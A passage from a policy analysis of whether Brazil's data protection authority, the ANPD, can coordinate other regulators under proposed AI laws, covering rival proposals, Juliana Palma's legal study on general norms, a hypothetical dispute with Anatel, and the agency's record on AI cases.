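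The Digital ECA may well help the agency with AI in the long run. The government created the 200 career posts when it gave the agency the new law to enforce, and it probably would not have created so many for data protection alone. Some of the skills also carry over, because staff who assess age-estimation software have to judge its error rates and its effects on different groups, as they would with many AI systems. The enforcement themes that ANPD (2025) proposed for 2026 and 2027 include both children online and AI. Lobato (2026) reports in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that the agency is setting up an AI centre.

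So far, though, the Digital ECA has used more of the agency's capacity than it has added. Most of the agency's recent growth comes from temporary employees, whose posts the government authorised in 2024, before that law existed. The career posts that came with the law are empty, and the first specialists will not sit their exams until 2027. Once hired, they will have to enforce the data protection law and the Digital ECA as well as any AI law.

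The postponed vote on the AI bill gives the ANPD some time to catch up, and it could start by finishing its pending data protection rules. The executive's SIA bill would have the agency set the format for algorithmic impact assessments, but in June it was still analysing the likely effects of its rule on data protection impact assessments. Its guide to high-risk data processing, also relevant to its future AI work, was waiting for the board. If Congress passed the AI bills early in 2027, the agency might have to write AI rules on both subjects before it had finished the data protection versions.

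## Would other regulators follow the ANPD on AI?

Both AI bills would require other regulators to write their AI rules within the ANPD's general norms. Some of those regulators are older and much richer than the ANPD, and none would be subordinate to it. They would probably follow its norms when complying was easy. If they disagreed with a norm, neither bill would give the ANPD a quick way to make them comply.

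### The case for the ANPD

In May 2024, before the Senate had chosen a coordinator, the ANPD proposed itself for the role in *PL 2338* (2024). It argued that AI cuts across sectors and that its own work already does, because data protection law applies to companies and public bodies in every field. It accepted that regulators such as Anatel and the central bank should keep their powers over AI in their own markets.

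The ANPD also asked senators to define the coordinator as a body that is not hierarchically subordinate to another and whose directors serve fixed terms, because the coordinator would have to regulate the government as well as companies. The ANPD itself did not have all the guarantees it listed until it became a regulatory agency the following year.

CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de IA* welcomed the choice of the ANPD as consistent with the agency's work on the LGPD. CGI.br endorsed the ANPD again in a 2026 technical note.

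Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, argued the opposite to the Chamber's AI committee in September 2025. She said that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data and that most AI applications don't involve any.

She may well be right about AI in general, since software that predicts when a turbine will fail needs no personal data. But the Senate AI bill's main duties apply to high-risk uses, and many of those involve decisions about people. A speaker at an earlier Senate hearing made this point about employment, border control and health, according to LGPD Brasil's *Audiência pública destaca regulação da IA*. The same speaker called the distinction between personal and non-personal data very fluid.

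That answers only half of Kaufman's objection. It shows that the ANPD would already have legal authority over the data in many high-risk systems, but not that it could judge how well they work. For example, the ANPD might know that an X-ray tool processes patients' data, but it would depend on the health regulator, Anvisa, to find out how many tumours the tool misses.

### Anatel, the ministries or a new agency

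In May 2024, the ANPD's main rival for the coordinating role was Anatel, and the federal government was to choose between them, according to *AI regulations bill pending government clarification*. Anatel had advantages, including a much larger budget, but it is a sectoral regulator. It has no more expertise in medicine or credit than the ANPD, and it would have had to coordinate other agencies while defending its own field.

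At the Chamber's hearing on 16 September 2025, Alexandre Freire, a board member representing Anatel, urged deputies to drop the idea of a single supervisory authority, according to *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary of the hearing for the committee. He did not ask for Anatel to be given the role. Freire argued that only a sectoral agency knows the right moment to act against a company in its field. His views matter more now because Anatel put him forward as its interim president in November 2026.

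Freire gave the example of data centres, which he thought no agency could regulate alone because they concern the telecoms, electricity and water agencies. This is a good argument against a single regulator, but it also shows why somebody has to coordinate the three agencies. Freire's answer was article 29 of the Agencies Law, which already lets agencies issue joint rules. They can do so only when they agree, and the law's list of agencies does not include the central bank.

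Kaufman wanted ministries to set up new departments to regulate AI in sectors that have no regulator. Under her plan, the labour ministry would probably oversee software that ranks job applicants. Sectoral agencies would have the final say in their own sectors, because she doubted that the ANPD or any other central agency could learn enough about so many fields. Every two years, the members of the SIA would elect one of themselves as coordinator, to harmonise rules and share good practice.

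Ministries know their fields, but they answer to the President, and the government is a large user of AI. Renan Gaya, of the management ministry, told the same hearing that 42 public bodies were using 117 AI tools. Kaufman's plan would also require several ministries to build regulatory expertise at the same time, and she accepted that they would need training first.

Some people also support creating a new AI regulator. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) analyses hearings held by the Chamber of Deputies' special committee on AI between May and September 2025. Some speakers feared that giving the job to the ANPD or Anatel would overload them and make regulators' powers overlap. Others replied that using existing agencies would be cheaper and legally safer. The study anonymises the speakers, so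 readers cannot tell who took which side.

The fear of overloading the ANPD is reasonable, because it still has many rules to finish. But a new agency would start with no staff or rules, and it would have to win over the same older regulators.

Most of the witnesses who discussed governance in September accepted some kind of network of regulators but disagreed about how strong the coordinator should be. Gaya supported sectoral agencies with a central regulator. Hermano Barros Tercius, of the communications ministry, wanted the bill to make clearer that sectoral agencies prevail over the coordinator on specific points. Government bodies have played a large part in this debate, and they stand to gain or lose power from it. They supplied 57% of the speakers at the August 2025 hearing on governance, and universities supplied none.

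The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, has not settled the question either. He told the September hearing that the law must make clear who is in charge, because a weak coordinator could be ineffective. But he also raised the possibility of agencies taking turns on a decision-making council. A rotating coordinator would have little time to build expertise. If the members elected it, as Kaufman proposed, it would also have little reason to press them. Since Ribeiro is writing the Chamber's version of the bill, the ANPD can't yet count on the role.

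### What counts as a general norm?

The most detailed legal study of the problem is *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (Palma, 2025), by the law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights organisation that sent the Chamber its own proposals for redrafting the Senate AI bill, commissioned the study. It supports the ANPD as coordinator but also recommends limits on several of the agency's powers.

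Palma starts from the bill's distinction between general norms and specific rules. In her reading, general norms give people the same basic rights and procedures in every sector, while specific rules cover matters such as how a hospital should test a diagnostic tool. She describes the coordinator as a generalist that should deal with specific questions only in exceptional cases.

Palma wants no hierarchy between the ANPD and the sectoral authorities, because an ANPD that could overrule them whenever it liked would gradually become the super-agency that the SIA is supposed to avoid. Many sectoral authorities also have legal guarantees of independence. She therefore objects to article 50 of the Senate AI bill, which would let the ANPD set the procedure for penalties under the law. She would limit that power to the ANPD's own cases or have the ANPD share it with the sectoral authorities.

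The weak point in the division is that the bill does not define a general norm. Palma warns that the ANPD could read the term so broadly that it took over matters meant for sectoral authorities. She would limit general norms to four subjects:

- matters that a statute specifically assigns to the ANPD;
- how people exercise their rights under the AI law;
- safeguards against systemic risks and emergencies;
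- the coordination of the SIA itself.

This list would still be open to dispute, because almost any AI rule could affect how people exercise their rights. But it would give a court a standard to apply, which the present wording hardly does.

Several articles require the ANPD to act "in collaboration" with the other members of the SIA, but it is also unclear whether those members must agree. Palma reads the phrase as giving them a chance to comment, since waiting for every member's approval would paralyse the system. She proposes writing that meaning into the law so that nobody could challenge a norm because one regulator had opposed it. The executive's SIA bill already does this for general norms.

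Some powers overlap by design. For example, the ANPD and the sectoral authorities could each set rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Palma thinks companies might look for the regulator with the most convenient rules. She would give the ANPD mainly the riskiest tests and those that span sectors, and leave most others to the sectoral authorities.

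### Three ways to coordinate

Palma's first tool is a shared rule-making agenda, a website run by the ANPD that would list every AI rule SIA members were preparing. Members could comment when work on a rule began, and again when a new draft appeared after public consultation. Their comments would not be binding, but they would reveal conflicts before a rule took effect. Two regulators working on the same subject could then write a joint rule, or drop their separate projects and agree on a date to start a common one.

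This is probably the most useful of Palma's proposals for the effort it requires. Regulators can't rely on their existing procedures to reveal conflicts, because federal agencies often skip the formal analysis of a rule's likely effects. She cites a survey by the university FGV Direito Rio that found no such analysis for 50.1% of their rules.

Her second tool is the coordinated decision, in which regulators meet, identify the main questions and record what they agree on. They must then include the agreed points in their rules. Since 2021, federal law has allowed a version of this for decisions involving at least three bodies, but Palma knows of no case in which the government has used it. She proposes a simpler version that needs only two regulators. The three-body minimum may partly explain the lack of use, but agencies may also see little benefit in sharing a decision they can take alone.

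The third tool is a way to settle conflicts. A sectoral authority could appeal against an ANPD norm that was not really general, harmed its sector or created pointless bureaucracy. The ANPD could appeal against a sectoral rule that contradicted a general norm or broke an agreement. The appeal would suspend the disputed rule. If the body that issued the rule rejected the appeal, the dispute could go to a conciliation chamber at the AGU, the federal government's legal office.

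These appeals would give the ANPD a remedy it now lacks, but any sectoral authority could also use them to delay the ANPD's norms. A strict deadline for deciding appeals would reduce that risk. Palma's draft articles cover the shared agenda and coordinated decisions but not the appeals, so Congress would have to work out the details.

The executive's SIA bill contains only parts of what she proposes:

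| Palma's tool | Closest provision in the executive's SIA bill | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rule-making agenda | The ANPD consults SIA members before it issues a general norm and publishes its analysis of their comments | A common list of the rules that all members are preparing |
| Coordinated decisions | The ANPD can sign agreements with other members on how to divide their work | A procedure for reaching a joint decision |
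| Settlement of conflicts | The CBIA can set guidelines on coordinating the sectoral authorities' powers | An appeal, and a deadline for resolving it |

The agreements could still be valuable. Palma considers Anatel fully capable of regulating AI, and points out that the ANPD will need a different relationship with it than with a regulator that is still learning. An agreement can reflect that difference better than a statute can. But no regulator has to sign one, and the regulators most likely to resist the ANPD need its help least.

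The CBIA is poorly suited to settling disputes between regulators neutrally, because ministers would be deciding questions that the law was meant to leave to independent agencies.

### A dispute with Anatel

Suppose the ANPD issued a general norm requiring companies to update their algorithmic impact assessments every year, and Anatel then allowed operators to update them only every three years for high-risk software that manages telecoms networks. The industry would support Anatel. Marcos Ferrari, who heads the telecoms companies' association Conexis, told the September 2025 hearing that such software does not affect fundamental rights and should not count as high-risk.

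Under the Senate AI bill, the ANPD and Anatel would each have a legal argument for deciding how often companies must update their assessments. Article 46 lets the ANPD issue binding norms on how companies carry out assessments, and article 48 requires sectoral authorities to observe its general norms. But article 25 gives both agencies power over updates. Under its fifth paragraph, the ANPD sets general criteria, including the frequency of updates, and under its sixth, the sectoral authority regulates the criteria and the frequency. Anatel could also cite article 16, under which its view prevails on technical questions.

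The bill does not say whether the ANPD's annual deadline is a minimum for every sector or whether the right interval depends on the technology. The ANPD would have the better case if the deadline is a minimum, and Anatel would if the interval depends on the technology.

The executive's SIA bill has a clearer procedure for the first stage. After consulting Anatel, the ANPD could reject its objections and issue the norm. If Anatel adopted its three-year rule anyway, the ANPD could not annul it. The two agencies could negotiate an agreement or a joint rule, but Anatel would be under no pressure to do so quickly.

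If the ANPD and another regulator failed to agree, the ANPD could turn to the AGU even without Palma's reforms. Under Brazil's mediation law (Law 13.140 of 2015), the AGU conciliates legal disputes between federal bodies, and the attorney general decides them if conciliation fails. The President appoints the attorney general and can dismiss them at any time, so this route would take the dispute back to the government. A court might also have to decide, for example if an operator challenged a penalty.

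The ANPD would probably win the legal argument, because sectoral rules have to respect general norms. In the meantime, Anatel would receive the operators' assessments and inspect their systems, so the operators would have good reason to follow Anatel's three-year rule. Companies could therefore follow an older agency's rule for months or even years, even if that agency was wrong about the law.

### The ANPD's record on AI

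The ANPD has worked on AI regulation for longer than its unfinished rules suggest. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023) examined how the original AI bill overlapped with the LGPD. In its 2024 proposals, the agency advised senators to replace separate definitions of foundation models and generative AI with a single definition of general-purpose systems, arguing that definitions based on today's technology would soon be out of date. The advice was sensible and shows that the agency's staff understood both the technology and the drafting problem.

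The ANPD's best-known AI case concerned Meta. In July 2024, within days of a new Meta policy taking effect, the agency ordered the company to stop using Brazilians' personal data from Facebook and Instagram to train its generative AI, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. Meta also agreed not to use the data of under-18s for the time being.

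The case is good evidence that the ANPD can regulate AI when personal data is the issue, but weak evidence that it can coordinate other regulators, because it used its own powers under the LGPD and needed no other regulator's consent. The same is true of its 2025 inspections of facial recognition.

In January 2026, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and Senacon, the justice ministry's consumer protection office, jointly recommended that X stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. They agreed quickly, but the harm was obvious and none of them had to give up a rule or a power to take part.

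The ANPD's cooperation agreements have a similar limitation. Its partners include Senacon and the competition authority, Cade, whose work also crosses sectors. Such agreements help public bodies exchange information and avoid duplicating work, but they do not show whether a sectoral regulator such as Anatel or the central bank would change one of its own rules because the ANPD asked it to.

The ANPD is also trying to learn more about AI. It chose three startups for a regulatory sandbox on AI, and in September 2026 it announced an AI centre. The sandbox should give its staff practical experience of how companies build and explain their systems, although three startups are too few to represent the market. The centre is too new to judge. If the two projects give the ANPD expertise that other regulators lack, those regulators may be more willing to take its advice.

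Other bodies are making AI rules without the ANPD. Startupi reported that when Congress postponed its vote in July, companies still had to adapt immediately to the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 elections. The ANPD could not expect to make the court conform under the Senate AI bill, because the bill defines sectoral authorities as bodies of the federal executive.

Before Congress votes, the ANPD could start testing how well it works with regulators in the executive branch. At the September 2025 hearing, Alexandre Amorim, the president of the state technology company Serpro, proposed a provisional SIA that would begin trials before the permanent system was ready. The ANPD could use it to draft a common impact assessment with Anatel or the central bank, and would soon learn how much each regulator was willing to change.
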